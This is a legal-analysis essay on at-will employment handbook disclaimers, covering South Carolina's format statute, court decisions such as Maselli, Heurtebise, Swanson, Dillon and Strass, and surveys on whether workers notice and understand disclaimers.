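Cardine was right that the majority gave employers little guidance, and its complaint about the disclaimer's appearance is weak because the heading was "Handbook Disclaimer". Its objection to the wording was stronger. Cardine cited two clauses that other courts had accepted, one from Sears, Roebuck and one from a New York employer, and both let the company end employment "with or without cause". Life Care's disclaimer had no equivalent wording. Anyone who takes a job knows that managers can dismiss people, but may not know that they can do it for no reason.

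### South Carolina's statute

South Carolina has done roughly what Cardine wanted, at least for how a disclaimer must look. In 1993, one of its appeal courts rejected a disclaimer on the second page of a handbook section headed "Welcome". In 2004, the General Assembly replaced this case-by-case approach with a fixed format in section 41-1-110 of the state code. South Carolina LLR, the state's labor department, prints the text in its notice *South Carolina Employment-at-Will Law*.

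Under the statute, a handbook issued after June 30, 2004 creates no contract if the employer conspicuously disclaims one. The disclaimer must be on the first page, in underlined capital letters, and the employee must sign it. A disclaimer in another document, such as a separate policy or procedure, must follow the same format but does not need a signature. A judge decides whether the disclaimer is conspicuous. Counsel Stack's *South Carolina § 41-1-110* (2026) has the same wording, so the rule still stands.

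The law firm Barnes & Thornburg writes in *The State of Employment Law* that South Carolina goes further than other states, but that an employer that gets the format wrong does not necessarily lose at-will employment. This is because, under the statute, a proper disclaimer prevents a handbook from creating a contract, but a handbook without one is not automatically a contract. The employee still has to show that the employer promised something.

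The statute does not prescribe any wording. If Wakefern had printed "not contractual" in underlined capitals on page one and collected signatures, it would have met the format requirements, but a South Carolina judge might still have had to decide whether the phrase disclaimed anything. The format also does not guarantee that employees will read or understand the notice. Researchers have tested separately whether they do.

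### Signed acknowledgments

Many employers ask staff to sign a form acknowledging receipt of the handbook. A signature helps prove that the employee had the document, which can help either side. According to the New Jersey Courts instructions, a jury may treat a general acknowledgment form as a sign that the employer meant the manual to be binding. If the form contains a valid disclaimer, however, the manual has no contractual effect. Sanchez had signed a tear-out card, but she had agreed only to familiarize herself with the handbook's contents, and the card did not protect Life Care.

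A New Jersey blood bank did better in *Stroli v. Bergen Community Blood Services, Inc* (2015). Deborah Stroli, a nurse who had resigned in 2006, sued for severance pay under the handbook, which contained two disclaimers. On page 11, under the underlined heading "Employment At-Will", the handbook stated that the blood bank could dismiss any employee at any time, with or without notice or cause. The page that Stroli signed stated that neither the handbook nor any other policy created an employment contract. She objected that this second statement was not labeled a disclaimer, but the judges did not require a label. They held that both statements were plain and placed where employees would notice them.

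Stroli's case was weak in other ways. The severance policy applied to employees who lost their jobs involuntarily, and even then payment was at the blood bank's "sole discretion". She also testified that she knew she was an at-will employee and that the blood bank could dismiss her for a wart on her nose. But in South Carolina, the at-will statement on page 11 would not have met the format required for a handbook.

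A much shorter disclaimer worked in *Hernandez v. Toys "R" Us, Inc.* (2012). Erly Hernandez, who worked in human resources at a company warehouse, lost her job after clocking in ten to fifteen colleagues who had been kept outside by a fire drill. She argued that the company's manual entitled her to appeal to a panel of fellow employees, whose decision would be "final and binding on the Company". But she had signed an acknowledgment form with a statement, just above her signature, that the manual was "not a contract for employment". In its list of offenses, the company had also reserved the power to dismiss staff with or without cause. The trial judge dismissed the case, partly because Hernandez had never asked for a panel, and the appeal judges affirmed in a few lines.

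### What is a "contract of employment"?

In 2018, different judges of the same appeal court looked much more closely at a similar phrase. Angela Maselli claimed that Valley National Bank had failed to enforce the anti-harassment rules in its code of conduct when her supervisor bullied her. She said this led her to take medical leave and return to a different unit, where she later lost her job in a downsizing. She accepted that she was an at-will employee.

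In *Maselli v. Valley National Bancorp* (2018), the bank relied on a passage on the first substantive page of its code, under the bold heading "Employment is at Will". The first paragraph stated plainly that either side could end the job at any time, with or without cause. The second said that nothing in the code was "a contract of employment" or a contract for a fixed term. The judges agreed that the passage was prominent, but thought a reasonable employee could take "contract of employment" to mean a contract to employ her. On that reading, the bank had disclaimed any promise to keep Maselli in her job, but not a promise to follow its own code while she worked there. Because both readings were plausible, the judges left the question to a jury.

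*Maselli* is more persuasive than *Hernandez*, where the judges didn't consider whether "contract for employment" covered a promise about appeals. Neither is precedent, because both opinions are unpublished and bind only the parties. An employer can't safely assume the shorter phrase will be enough, especially if the dispute is about something other than dismissal.

By October 2019, the cover of Valley National Bank's *Code of Conduct and Ethics* (2019) carried a new notice, with the word "DISCLAIMER" and a statement that the code does not establish a binding contract and contains "no promise of any kind". The bank also reserves the power to change wages, policies and working conditions without anyone's agreement. Much of this comes straight from *Woolley*, and it deals with Maselli's argument. But the cover does not mention dismissal. The at-will statement is on page 6, in a section on the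 workplace, under the subheading "Equal Employment Opportunity". Someone claiming protection against dismissal could argue that the bank put the at-will statement in the wrong place.

### Rewriting a weak disclaimer

Ruth's freight company promised its staff two written warnings before dismissing anyone for poor work. Suppose that page three of its handbook also contains this paragraph, in the same type as everything around it:

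> **Welcome aboard**
>
> We are delighted to have you with us. This handbook is a guide to our policies and does not constitute a contract of employment. Its terms are subject to interpretation and revision at the Company's discretion. We hope you will enjoy a long career here.

Wakefern, Mobil, Life Care and Valley all made mistakes like the ones in this paragraph.

| Part of the paragraph | Fault | Source of the objection |
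|---|---|---|
| Page three, under "Welcome aboard" | Ruth has no reason to look for a legal notice in a greeting | *McDonald* |
| Ordinary type, no border | Nothing draws her eye to it | *Nicosia*, *McDonald*, *Sanchez* |
| "a guide to our policies" | She may infer that the company intends to follow the guide | *McDonald* |
| "does not constitute a contract of employment" | It is a lawyer's phrase, and may cover only a promise to keep employing her | *Nicosia*, *Maselli* |
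| "subject to interpretation and revision" | The company can change the rule on warnings, but she does not learn that it can ignore the rule in the meantime | *Nicosia* |
| "a long career here" | It hints at job security | New Jersey Courts |
| No mention of dismissal | She does not learn that the company can fire her without cause | *Nicosia*, *Sanchez* |

A better version would be on a page of its own at the front, with a space for Ruth's signature:

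> **YOU CAN LOSE YOUR JOB AT ANY TIME, WITH OR WITHOUT A REASON**
>
> YOU MAY LEAVE THIS COMPANY WHENEVER YOU LIKE. THE COMPANY MAY ALSO DISMISS YOU WHENEVER IT LIKES, WITH OR WITHOUT A GOOD REASON AND WITHOUT NOTICE, UNLESS THE LAW FORBIDS IT.
>
> THE COMPANY DOES NOT HAVE TO GIVE YOU THE WARNINGS DESCRIBED IN THIS HANDBOOK BEFORE DISMISSING YOU.
>
> NOTHING IN THIS HANDBOOK IS A PROMISE OR A CONTRACT OF ANY KIND. THE COMPANY MAY CHANGE YOUR PAY, YOUR WORKING CONDITIONS AND ANY POLICY WITHOUT ASKING YOU.

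Ruth can learn the consequence from the heading alone. The first paragraph covers Chagares's three points, and the last follows the model wording in *Woolley*. It also rules out every kind of contract, not only a contract of employment, which addresses Maselli's argument. The paragraph on warnings covers the promise she is most likely to rely on. Without it, she could argue that a specific promise about warnings outweighs a general denial of any contract.

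*Check Your Employment At-Will Disclaimers*, lawyer Lawrence Del Rossi's commentary on *Maselli*, also recommends a separate page, typically right after the cover. For South Carolina, the company should make this the first page of the handbook, underline the text and have Ruth sign it. New Jersey judges would very probably accept the notice. Wyoming is less certain, since its Supreme Court declined to approve any wording in advance. The court in *McDonald* also considered how the employer had dealt with its staff.

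### What disclaiming costs the employer

Once Ruth knows she can't count on the warnings, the company can expect less loyalty from her in return for them. An employer that disclaims its handbook can also lose the power to enforce it against employees.

Theresa Heurtebise did software support for Reliable Business Computers in Michigan. In July 1990, she and a male colleague came back late from a working lunch. She alleged that the company fired her but not him, and she sued for sex discrimination. The company asked the court to send her case to arbitration, a private hearing in place of a trial. The handbook required arbitration for disputes over money, and when she was hired she had signed a form agreeing to follow the handbook.

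The Michigan Court of Appeals sided with the company. It cited *Toussaint*, a decision that had protected employees, for the rule that a handbook term can bind without mutual agreement. It thought the handbook's disclaimer covered only at-will employment, not the arbitration clause.

Those judges had not seen the whole handbook. Heurtebise persuaded the Michigan Supreme Court to add all seventy-one pages to the record, including an opening statement that the company's policies "do not create any employment or personal contract, express or implied". The company had also kept the right to change any policy at its sole discretion. In *Heurtebise v. Reliable Business Computers* (1996), the court held that the company had not intended to be bound by any part of the handbook, so there was no agreement to arbitrate despite Heurtebise's signature.

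The appeal judges in *Heurtebise* read Reliable's disclaimer narrowly, much as the New Jersey judges later read Valley's in *Maselli*. The Michigan Supreme Court then read Reliable's disclaimer broadly. Valley lost because the narrow reading left it open to a claim under its code, and Reliable lost because the broad reading meant it could not enforce its arbitration clause.

Michigan courts still follow *Heurtebise*, even when employees have signed the arbitration clause itself. In *Chambers v. Catholic Charities of Shiawassee and Genesee Counties* (2022), two Black employees sued for race discrimination and retaliation. In 2013 each had signed a form agreeing to arbitrate such claims in exchange for continued employment. But the form was the last page of an "Open Door Policy" in the charity's personnel manual, with the manual's name and logo at the top, and the arbitration procedure disclaimed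 "any contract of employment". The Michigan Court of Appeals held that the charity, like the employer in *Heurtebise*, had not intended to be bound, and let the women go to court. The judges said there was no bright-line rule and considered whether there was a disclaimer, whether the arbitration agreement was a separate document, whether the employee had signed it, and whether the employer could change it alone.

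An employer that wants to hold its staff to something should therefore put it in a separate contract without the disclaimer, though judges may still examine the terms. In July 2025, the Michigan Supreme Court considered a signed "Employee Handbook Acknowledgment" that gave a worker named Rayford only 180 days to sue. According to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2025), the court held that when such a time limit comes in a standard form that the employee had no power to negotiate, judges must check whether it is reasonable and whether it is unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce. A second State Bar of Michigan summary reports that an appeal court applied the ruling that December to an arbitration clause in Best Buy's job application and agreement, and upheld the clause.

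## Do readers notice and understand disclaimers?

Judges ask for a prominent, plain disclaimer because they expect an ordinary employee to learn from it that she can be fired without a good reason. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested parts of that expectation by asking workers what the law of dismissal is, showing people handbook promises with and without disclaimers, and measuring whether capital letters help people read a contract.

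### What workers believe about dismissal

Defenders of at-will employment often assume that workers know the rule. The law professor Richard Epstein wrote in 1984 that the phrase "at will" has "the convenient virtue of meaning just what it says". On this view, workers who accept a job without negotiating for job security prefer something else, such as better pay.

Kim (1997), in *Bargaining with Imperfect Information*, tested the assumption by surveying job seekers waiting to file unemployment claims at six state offices in and around St. Louis, Missouri, between August and October 1996. Of 398 people approached, 337 filled in the questionnaire. It described eight dismissals, ruled out any contract or discrimination, and asked respondents what a court would decide, regardless of the outcome they preferred.

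| Reason for the dismissal | Respondents who thought it unlawful | Missouri law |
|---|---|---|
| The company dislikes the employee | 89.0% | Lawful |
| The company wrongly believes the employee stole money | 87.2% | Lawful |
| The company wants to hire someone cheaper | 82.2% | Lawful |
| The employee told a supervisor about a colleague's theft | 79.2% | Lawful |
| There is not enough work | 18.7% | Lawful |
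| The employee's work is poor | 7.7% | Lawful |
| The employee reported fire violations to the government | 88.7% | Unlawful |
| The employee refused to take part in illegal billing | 87.2% | Unlawful |

Poor work and lack of work would justify a dismissal even under a just-cause rule, so the other six questions are the better test. On those, 63 percent of respondents got exactly two right, the score someone would get by calling every dismissal unlawful. Fewer than one in ten got more than half right. Scores rose a little with education, from an average of 35 percent among respondents without a high school diploma to 50 percent among the eighteen who had been to graduate school.

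People who have just lost a job may describe the law as they wish it were, or worry that a wrong answer will cost them their benefits. Kim tried to prevent this, partly by stating in bold that the benefits office would not see the forms. She admitted that she could not tell whether her sample knew more or less about the law than other workers. Losing a job may teach people the law, but people who know the law may also be better at avoiding employers who fire unfairly.

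Kim's second study, *Norms, learning, and law* (1999), makes it less likely that an unusual sample explains her first results. Workers in New York and California gave very similar answers, even though New York's judges wanted specific language and proof of reliance before they would enforce a handbook promise, while California's enforced even general assurances. The workers were therefore probably not learning their beliefs from the courts. Kim suggested that employers' ordinary practices may create a norm of fairness, which workers then mistake for a legal rule.

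### A plain at-will clause

In her first survey, Kim also tested whether a written statement from the company would change the answer. She asked four more questions in which a company dismissed someone to hire a cheaper replacement, varying only the company's earlier statement. In one version, the company stated in its personnel manual that it could dismiss people "at any time, for any reason, with or without cause". Judges in New Jersey and Wyoming had faulted employers for leaving out words like these. Respondents could hardly miss the clause because it was part of the question, yet 62.6 percent said the dismissal was unlawful.

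The clause raised the share of respondents who called the same dismissal lawful from 17.8 percent, when there was no statement from the company, to 36.2 percent. But 74 percent of the 277 people who had started with the wrong answer kept it.

Promises changed respondents' answers more easily. Sixty respondents had known that a company could replace someone to save money. Of those, 58 percent changed their answer when the manual promised dismissal for "just and sufficient cause only", and 45 percent did so when it only used the word "permanent". Kim counted them as mistaken because the Missouri Supreme Court had held in 1988 that an employer does not make an offer by issuing a handbook. Many of the 58 percent would have been right under New Jersey law.

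It is harder to say what the 74 percent were thinking. Some may have misread the clause. Others may have understood that the company claimed the power to dismiss people for any reason but believed the law did not allow it. They would reason that a sentence in a manual cannot make arbitrary dismissal legal, just as it cannot make racial discrimination legal. Their mistake is about the law rather than what the manual promises, so a statement that the handbook is not a contract will not correct it.

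The rewritten notice for Ruth, the dispatcher, has this weakness. It lets the freight company dismiss her without a good reason "unless the law forbids it", and most of Kim's respondents would have thought the law forbids exactly that. The exception is accurate and the company needs it, but the notice could correct the mistake by adding, "The law does not require us to have a good reason."

The survey also complicates Justice Levin's argument in *Toussaint* that fair policies give a company a loyal workforce. When the manual promised just cause, 81.9 percent of all respondents called the cost-saving dismissal unlawful, and almost exactly the same proportion did when there was no promise. If people already believe they have just-cause protection, promising it in the handbook probably adds little to their loyalty. Levin's argument works better for specific procedures, because workers don't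 seem to assume that the law already provides them.

### Experiments on handbook promises

The evidence on procedures comes from Schmedemann (2003), who questioned 167 people in Minnesota for *Beyond Words*. They were 89 law and business students, who imagined themselves as a dismissed employee, 23 human resource managers, and 55 lawyers acting for the company or the employee. On average, the students disagreed that a non-union employer must consider an employee's explanation before firing her (2.78 on a scale from 1, strongly disagree, to 7, strongly agree) and that a senior manager must agree to the firing (2.87). Ruth probably wouldn't think the law entitles her to two warnings either, so the promise in her handbook gives her something she did not believe she had.

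In the main experiment, respondents read twelve versions of a story about a company that stated in a document that anyone dismissed for poor performance could discuss the decision with management. The company then dismissed an employee without giving him that chance. Respondents rated whether it had breached a legal contract. When the document was a handbook and there was no union, all four groups leaned slightly towards finding a breach, with averages between 4.42 and 4.90. The human resource managers were the most convinced.

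The company's past behavior affected every group. Human resource managers averaged 5.31 when the company had nearly always allowed the discussion and 4.47 when it never had. Co-workers' views on whether the company had to keep its promises mattered less, and made a statistically significant difference only for the human resource managers. Colleagues may matter in other ways, since the Roosevelt Institute (2020) reports that workers who regularly discuss workplace problems with each other understand their rights better.

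Lawyers cared more than the students about when the employee had read the document. The employees' lawyers averaged 4.89 if he had read it before he was hired and 3.77 if he had first seen it after his dismissal. The students' average differed by only about a third of a point. Their answers were therefore closer to *Woolley*, which protects an employee who never opened the manual, than to the stricter contract analysis that lawyers learn.

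The students and human resource managers also rated the company's moral obligation higher than its legal one, at 5.38 and 5.86. A disclaimer might remove the legal obligation in their eyes but not the moral one. The experiment did not test this, because the document had no disclaimer.

Schmedemann had tested disclaimers in a 1994 experiment with Judi McLean Parks. The strength of the verb in the promise and the presence of a disclaimer had the most influence on whether readers saw the text as a contract. Legal jargon, specific detail and a signature block mattered less. This is the most direct support for the courts' belief that a disclaimer changes how people read a handbook. It also suggests that the signature South Carolina requires is more useful as proof that the employee received the page than as a way to make her take it seriously.

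However, according to Kim, the sample consisted of 220 students and 46 lawyers, who all filled in the questionnaire as part of coursework on related topics. They had more reason to think about a disclaimer than a new employee who finds one among her tax forms and insurance papers. None of these researchers gave working employees a full handbook, with the disclaimer where an employer would put it, and asked them a month later what the disclaimer meant.

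### Fine print that contradicts an earlier promise

Research on consumers suggests that people can also take written terms too seriously. In experiments published in 2020, Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Roseanna Sommers described buyers who signed a contract without reading it after a seller lied about what they were buying. The written terms contradicted the lie. Lay respondents tended to think the contract still bound the buyer, while legally trained respondents were more doubtful. The fine print also made people less inclined to complain or take legal action.

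This seems to conflict with the St. Louis survey, where most people thought a written clause made no difference. The legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan uses "psychological contract" for the parties' own understanding of what they owe each other, which she argues is predictable even though it is not the same as the legal promise. People may accept that a signed document settles what the two sides agreed, but not that it can change what they believe the law requires. If so, Ruth might accept that a disclaimer had cancelled her two warnings and still insist that the company needed a good reason to dismiss her. Neither set of results tests this directly, because neither involved a handbook with both a written promise and a disclaimer.

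If people defer to fine print in this way, an overbroad disclaimer could discourage good claims as well as bad ones. In Missouri, an employee fired for refusing to take part in illegal billing has a claim regardless of the handbook's wording, but she may not pursue it if she takes "for any reason" literally.

### Capitals and color

Some people do not read a term, and others read it without understanding it. *Read But Not Understood?*, a study of homeowners insurance in the *Virginia Law Review*, treats these as separate problems with different remedies. Shorter contracts and highlighted terms may persuade people to read, but they do not make a difficult sentence easier to understand. New Jersey's requirement that disclaimers be prominent addresses the first problem, and its requirement that they be clear addresses the second.

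Capital letters are the traditional way to make a term prominent. In *ALL-CAPS*, Arbel and Toler (2020) found at least one paragraph in capitals in three-quarters of the standard contracts of the largest companies in the United States. They then ran what they describe as the first experimental test of whether capitals work. Capitals did not appreciably improve readers' consent to the terms, and there was some evidence that they harmed older readers. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend recent scholarship, conspicuous notice has largely replaced actual agreement in consumer contracts, so if the notice doesn't work, very little remains of the consumer's consent.

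*Color Helps Consumers Notice and Understand Contract Terms*, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies*, reports three experiments in which coloring a clause in an online contract markedly improved people's ability to recognize it, explain it and find information in it, without reducing their understanding of the other clauses. Putting the clause in capitals was ineffective. Webcam eye tracking suggests that color makes a clause stand out without making people spend longer on it. Color helped less when there were multiple clauses to pick out, so an employer that colored every important policy would probably lose most of the benefit.

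These findings cast doubt on South Carolina's requirement that handbook disclaimers appear in underlined capitals on the first page. The rule is easy for employers and judges to check, which is useful after years of argument over what counts as conspicuous, but it may not help employees much. In New Jersey, *Nicosia* allows color, so employers there can follow the evidence without giving up legal protection.

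Ruth's new notice is entirely in capitals. A better version for New Jersey would keep the wording, set everything below the heading in sentence case, and print the notice in a color used nowhere else in the handbook. In South Carolina, the company would have to keep the underlined capitals, though it could also print them in color. The experiments tested consumers reading online contracts, and employees reading a handbook may have more reason to pay attention. But the experiments give no reason to think that capitals help either group.

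### Does the mistake do any harm?

Jesse Rudy, in a defense of at-will employment, responded to the survey evidence by arguing that workers' mistaken beliefs may do little harm if employers rarely dismiss anyone without cause. Other defenders say that critics have exaggerated the number of unjust dismissals. This answer is reasonable for most workers most of the time. Even Hoffmann-La Roche seems to have followed its manual almost always. But a worker needs legal protection when her employer departs from its usual practice, as Ruth's new manager did, which is also when she would discover her mistake.

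Workers who mistakenly think the law already protects them may also see no need to bargain for job security or choose an employer that offers it. This weakens J. Hoult Verkerke's conclusion that his 1995 study strongly supported keeping the at-will rule because most employers and employees seemed to want it. He interviewed employers by telephone in California, Michigan, New York, Texas and Virginia about what their documents told staff about dismissal. He found that 52 percent expressly contracted for at-will employment, 33 percent specified nothing, and 15 percent promised to dismiss only for cause.

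Kim thought even the 15 percent was probably too high, because Verkerke had assumed that any employer whose documents listed specific grounds for dismissal meant to give enforceable protection. Courts in the five states treated such lists very differently. Kim's main objection, though, was that workers' silence reveals little about their preferences if they do not know which rule applies by default. Only half of her respondents had received a handbook before accepting their last job, so for the others even a well-drafted disclaimer would have come too late to affect their decision.

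The economist Louis Wilde and the law professor Alan Schwartz argued that a market can work without everyone understanding the terms. If enough customers compare offers, sellers must compete for them, and the rest benefit too. They estimated that about a third might be enough in a market for electric clothes dryers. Even by Kim's generous measure, fewer than 10 percent of her respondents knew enough about dismissal law. She also doubted that the model suited jobs, because a person who keeps looking after receiving an offer may lose it.

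Employers may have little reason to correct the mistake. In *How Wrong Are Employees About Their Rights?*, Estlund (2002) argues that employers benefit from it and that their own conduct may encourage it. *Discharge Policy Information In The Job Offer Letter*, by McKinney, Whitaker and Hindman, gives some idea of the benefit. In their experiment, implied promises of job security made an organization more attractive to recruits but had no discernible effect on what they thought it owed them, a better result for employers than Levin imagined.

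A disclaimer protects an employer against a lawsuit, but dismissing people unfairly still harms it because the remaining staff can notice how a colleague lost her job. In *Justice, Employment, and the Psychological Contract*, a study in the *Oregon Law Review*, respondents read one of twelve accounts of a dismissal. A fair reason and a fair procedure each improved their attitude to the company.

Some employers do not know the law either. Verkerke's interview notes described a significant proportion of them as "woefully ignorant" about the legal consequences of their employment practices. In Schmedemann's Minnesota study, human resource managers were close to neutral on whether a non-union employer could fire someone without telling her the reasons or letting her respond, while lawyers were fairly sure that it could. Managers who think they need a good reason will usually have one before they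 dismiss anybody, which supports Rudy's argument. But this protection depends on the manager's mistake, and workers may lose it once the manager talks to a lawyer.

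## Can detailed promises survive a general disclaimer?

An employee who notices and understands a disclaimer still has to reconcile it with the rest of the handbook. Ruth's freight company might state on the first page that nothing in the handbook binds it, then write on page twenty that it "will" give two written warnings before dismissing anyone for poor work. Some courts hold that a clear disclaimer on the first page prevails. Others hold that a definite procedure written in mandatory words can bind the employer despite a general disclaimer. Washington State's highest court set out an early test for such procedures.

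### Specific treatment in specific situations

Kenneth Thompson had worked for the St. Regis Paper Company for 17 years and had become a divisional controller when it asked him to resign. The next day it awarded him a $10,000 bonus for his work in the previous year. Thompson said the only explanation he got was that he "had stepped on somebody's toes". He suspected that the company was punishing him for accounting procedures he had introduced to comply with a federal anti-bribery law. According to *At Will Employment in Washington*, Wall's 1990 review of the case and its aftermath, Thompson relied partly on a company guide in which St. Regis promised to handle every termination in a "fair, reasonable and just" way.

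In *Thompson v. St. Regis Paper Co.* (1984), the Washington Supreme Court found no implied promise to dismiss only for just cause, but held that an employer can bind itself by creating an atmosphere of job security with "promises of specific treatment in specific situations". The employer must keep those promises if they induce an employee to stay and not look actively for other work. The court left for trial whether anything in St. Regis's guide met this test.

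In a specific-treatment promise, the employer commits to a definite action in a definite situation. Ruth's company made such a promise when it guaranteed two written warnings before a dismissal for poor work. "Fair, reasonable and just" specifies neither an action nor a situation, so nobody could work out from it what St. Regis had to do on a given day. Vermont's courts also treat an assurance of fair, just and equitable terminations as a general statement of policy, according to ALFA International's *Labor & Employment*.

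A policy's choice of verb also affects whether it is enforceable. In *Stewart v. Chevron* (1988), the Washington court reviewed a layoff policy that said "consideration should be given" to performance, experience and length of service. "Should" could be only a recommendation, and a manager could consider all three factors and still give them no weight. The court held that Chevron had promised nothing definite enough to enforce.

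Although the Washington judges drew heavily on *Toussaint*, they asked more of the employee. Justice Levin had thought it enough that the employer benefited from its workforce's trust. In Washington, the employee must have known about the promise and justifiably relied on it. Stewart had learned of Chevron's policy only after losing his job. Wall compares the reliance requirement to promissory estoppel and doubts that many employees actually rely on such promises. He argues that people who like their jobs rarely stay because of a termination policy, and that most probably don't think carefully about it until their own job is in danger. He accepts that a definite promise about individual dismissals makes reliance more believable.

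The *Thompson* court also remarked that an employer could avoid all this by stating conspicuously that nothing in its manual was part of the employment relationship. The court didn't need that remark to decide the case. Eight years later, it had to decide how much protection a disclaimer gave.

### A promise made after the disclaimer

Liquid Air Corporation hired H. Clarke Swanson in December 1983 to haul liquefied gas from its distribution center in Kent, Washington. It later mailed him a 200-page manual called "Your Employee Benefits". On page 6, the company stated that neither the manual nor any other company policy, written or verbal, created a contract or a promise of continued employment. Swanson looked closely at the section on health and welfare benefits but never read the disclaimer.

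In February 1985, during unrest among the drivers over dispatching and seniority, three managers came from Liquid Air's California headquarters for a two-day meeting. They gave the thirteen drivers a four-page Memorandum of Working Conditions and spent at least four hours on its discipline section. Under the memorandum, the company could dismiss a driver without notice for dishonesty, drinking or using drugs on duty, recklessness that caused an accident, or carrying unauthorized passengers. For all other misconduct, the company promised "at least one warning". According to Swanson, the labor relations manager said the company had written the memorandum specifically for this group because they had no union contract. When the drivers moved to join the Teamsters that summer, the same manager told them that Liquid Air would follow its rules and that they did not need a union.

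The following February, a colleague pushed Swanson into the lockers. Swanson put him in a choke hold and let him go, then did it again when the man came back at him. The fight lasted less than a minute. Swanson reported it himself, and Liquid Air dismissed him without a warning.

The company argued that its disclaimer covered everything it issued, including the later memorandum. In *Swanson v. Liquid Air Corporation* (1992), Justice Brachtenbach, who had also written *Thompson*, refused to treat a disclaimer as "an eternal escape hatch" for an employer that then made whatever promises suited it. An employer must give reasonable notice of a disclaimer, and Liquid Air had put this one in a benefits manual without drawing attention to it. Even if Swanson had had notice, a jury could find that the memorandum and the managers' assurances overrode the disclaimer. Brachtenbach added that an employer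 can change its position and agree to be bound, as Liquid Air may have done in 1985 despite its earlier disclaimer.

Liquid Air also claimed that Swanson had already had his warning, because its drivers' handbook prohibited fighting. But the prohibition was in a list of safety rules, alongside one about using the right tool for the job, without any mention of dismissal. Liquid Air complained that the court was allowing every driver "one free fight". Brachtenbach replied that the company could easily have added fighting to its list of offenses that justified immediate dismissal. That list strengthened the company's promise, because a driver could fairly assume that anything not on it would lead to a warning first. Swanson conceded, though, that the company could dismiss a murderer on the spot.

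All nine justices wanted a trial, though three gave the disclaimer more weight. Justice Dolliver pointed out that Liquid Air had devoted all of page 6 to it and had expressly mentioned policies and procedures as well as benefits. He would have held the disclaimer effective, but he still thought a jury should decide whether Swanson had justifiably relied on the memorandum despite it.

Other courts have reached similar results when the promise and the disclaimer were in different documents. In *Allabashi v. Lincoln National Sales Corp.* (1991), the Colorado Court of Appeals found an implied contract in termination procedures outside the handbook, despite the handbook's disclaimer, according to vLex's *Implied Contracts*. The Washington Supreme Court cited an Arizona case in which an Intel employee had signed an at-will agreement and received detailed disciplinary policies. The Arizona judges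 let a jury decide whether the policies had changed the agreement.

### Mixed messages in one manual

An employee will find it harder to explain away a disclaimer in the same manual as the promise. Champion Jogbra, a Vermont company, put a strong disclaimer in capitals on the first page of its manual. The company wrote that its policies were "guidelines only", formed no part of any contract, and made no commitment about how it would handle individual cases. It also wrote that it could dismiss anyone at any time, "with or without cause". This disclaimer would probably have satisfied the New Jersey judges in *Nicosia*.

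In 1996 and 1997, Jogbra developed a "Corrective Action Procedure" for the same manual. It required managers to use training and counseling, sorted offenses into three categories, set out disciplinary steps, and fixed how long a reprimand stayed active. Linda Dillon became a sales administrator there at the end of July 1998. Her supervisor told her she would need four to six months to feel comfortable in the job. On September 29, he told her that things weren't working out, and that he had come to this view within ten days of her starting. Jogbra did not take her through the procedure before moving her to a temporary post that ended in December.

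In *Dillon v. Champion Jogbra, Inc.* (2002), the Vermont Supreme Court held by three votes to two that Dillon's contract claim could go to a jury. The majority thought that the manual's first page and its disciplinary procedure sent employees "mixed messages" about whether they were at will. It also considered how Jogbra behaved. Dillon testified that the human resources manager had told her the company could not "just get rid of" people. The manager could recall only two cases in which Jogbra had not documented the steps. One had led to a legal claim, and the other involved theft, for which the manual allowed dismissal on the first offense. Dillon's separate claim in promissory estoppel failed because "four to six months" was an estimate of how long she would take to settle in, not a promise by her supervisor to keep her that long.

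Chief Justice Amestoy, dissenting, asked what more Jogbra could have written. It had stated in the procedure itself that the listed actions "should not be automatic" and that managers should review each case. He also found the evidence of practice unpersuasive, because Dillon knew of three dismissed colleagues and was certain that only one had received progressive discipline.

Amestoy has the better argument about the text. An employer needs a disclaimer only if something else in its handbook looks like a promise, so every useful disclaimer conflicts with another passage. If that conflict were enough to make a handbook ambiguous, no disclaimer could work. The majority's decision is easier to defend if it rested largely on Jogbra's practice, since employees who see managers follow a procedure every time have some reason to doubt that it is only a guideline. The evidence was stronger in a Washington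 case. According to LexPlug's *Payne v. Sunnyside Community Hospital*, the hospital's discipline policy referred to "steps to be followed", and the hospital had instructed its managers, including Payne herself, that they must follow the policy. The court let her claim go ahead despite an at-will disclaimer.

If an employer's practice counts as evidence of a contract, however, a company that faithfully follows its own procedure gives its employees better evidence than one that ignores it. An employer worried about lawsuits could conclude that it should sometimes skip steps.

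The mixed-messages argument also does not guarantee that an employee will win. In *Smith v. Shaw's Supermarkets, Inc.* (2019), a federal judge in Vermont ruled for the supermarket without a trial. Shaw's had dismissed a store director who touched a customer without his consent, and she argued that its progressive discipline policy created an implied contract.

### "Not a contract" in the District of Columbia

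Stephanie Strass was director of public affairs at the health plan Kaiser. Her department had lost staff, and in 1991 she developed high blood pressure, which her doctor attributed to her work. Kaiser suggested she join a program to assess whether she suited her job. In February 1992 she said she would join only if Kaiser made it a condition of keeping her job, and Kaiser dismissed her the same day. A jury awarded her a total of $525,047 for disability discrimination and breach of contract, but the trial judge, Patricia Wynn, set the verdict aside.

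Kaiser wrote in the introduction to its personnel manual that the manual "is not a contract, but rather a statement of the intention" of the company, and its employee handbook told staff not to take the manual as a promise. But its discipline policy stated that informal counseling "will occur" when a supervisor notices unsatisfactory work, and that "a discharge will be preceded by a final warning" except in cases of gross misconduct or gross negligence. In *Strass v. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan of Mid-Atlantic* (2000), two of the three judges on a District of Columbia Court of Appeals panel found the disclaimer "rationally at odds" with mandatory language like this. They held that the jury could reasonably have decided that Kaiser meant to be bound.

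They also noticed that Kaiser imposed duties on its staff in the same manual. For example, an employee who resigned without giving the required notice lost her accrued vacation pay. The Michigan judges in *Heurtebise* reasoned in the opposite direction, holding that an employer could not enforce a handbook it had disclaimed. Either way, a company has trouble arguing that a document binds only its employees.

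Kaiser described the procedure as "a guide for supervisors and employees to follow for most problems", which on its face makes the steps less mandatory than the later verbs suggest. The majority had less of an answer to this description, which it quoted only in a footnote.

The District of Columbia Court of Appeals had upheld a disclaimer seven years earlier, in *Smith v. Union Labor Life*. The insurer had written that its handbook was not an employment contract, and also that management jobs were "terminable at will". Kaiser had not included the second point in either passage, so an employee could read both disclaimers and still not learn that Kaiser claimed the power to dismiss her at any time. This difference partly reconciles the two cases, though the majority did not rest its decision on it.

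### The argument for letting the disclaimer decide

Judge Schwelb, dissenting in *Strass*, wrote that an agreement requires both sides to intend to be bound, and that Kaiser had stated "prominently and forcefully" that it did not. He said the manual described how Kaiser ordinarily did things but created no legal duty to do them that way, and that words like "shall" could not turn this description into a contract. He feared that the majority's decision would lead employers to stop writing down their ordinary procedures, which would help nobody.

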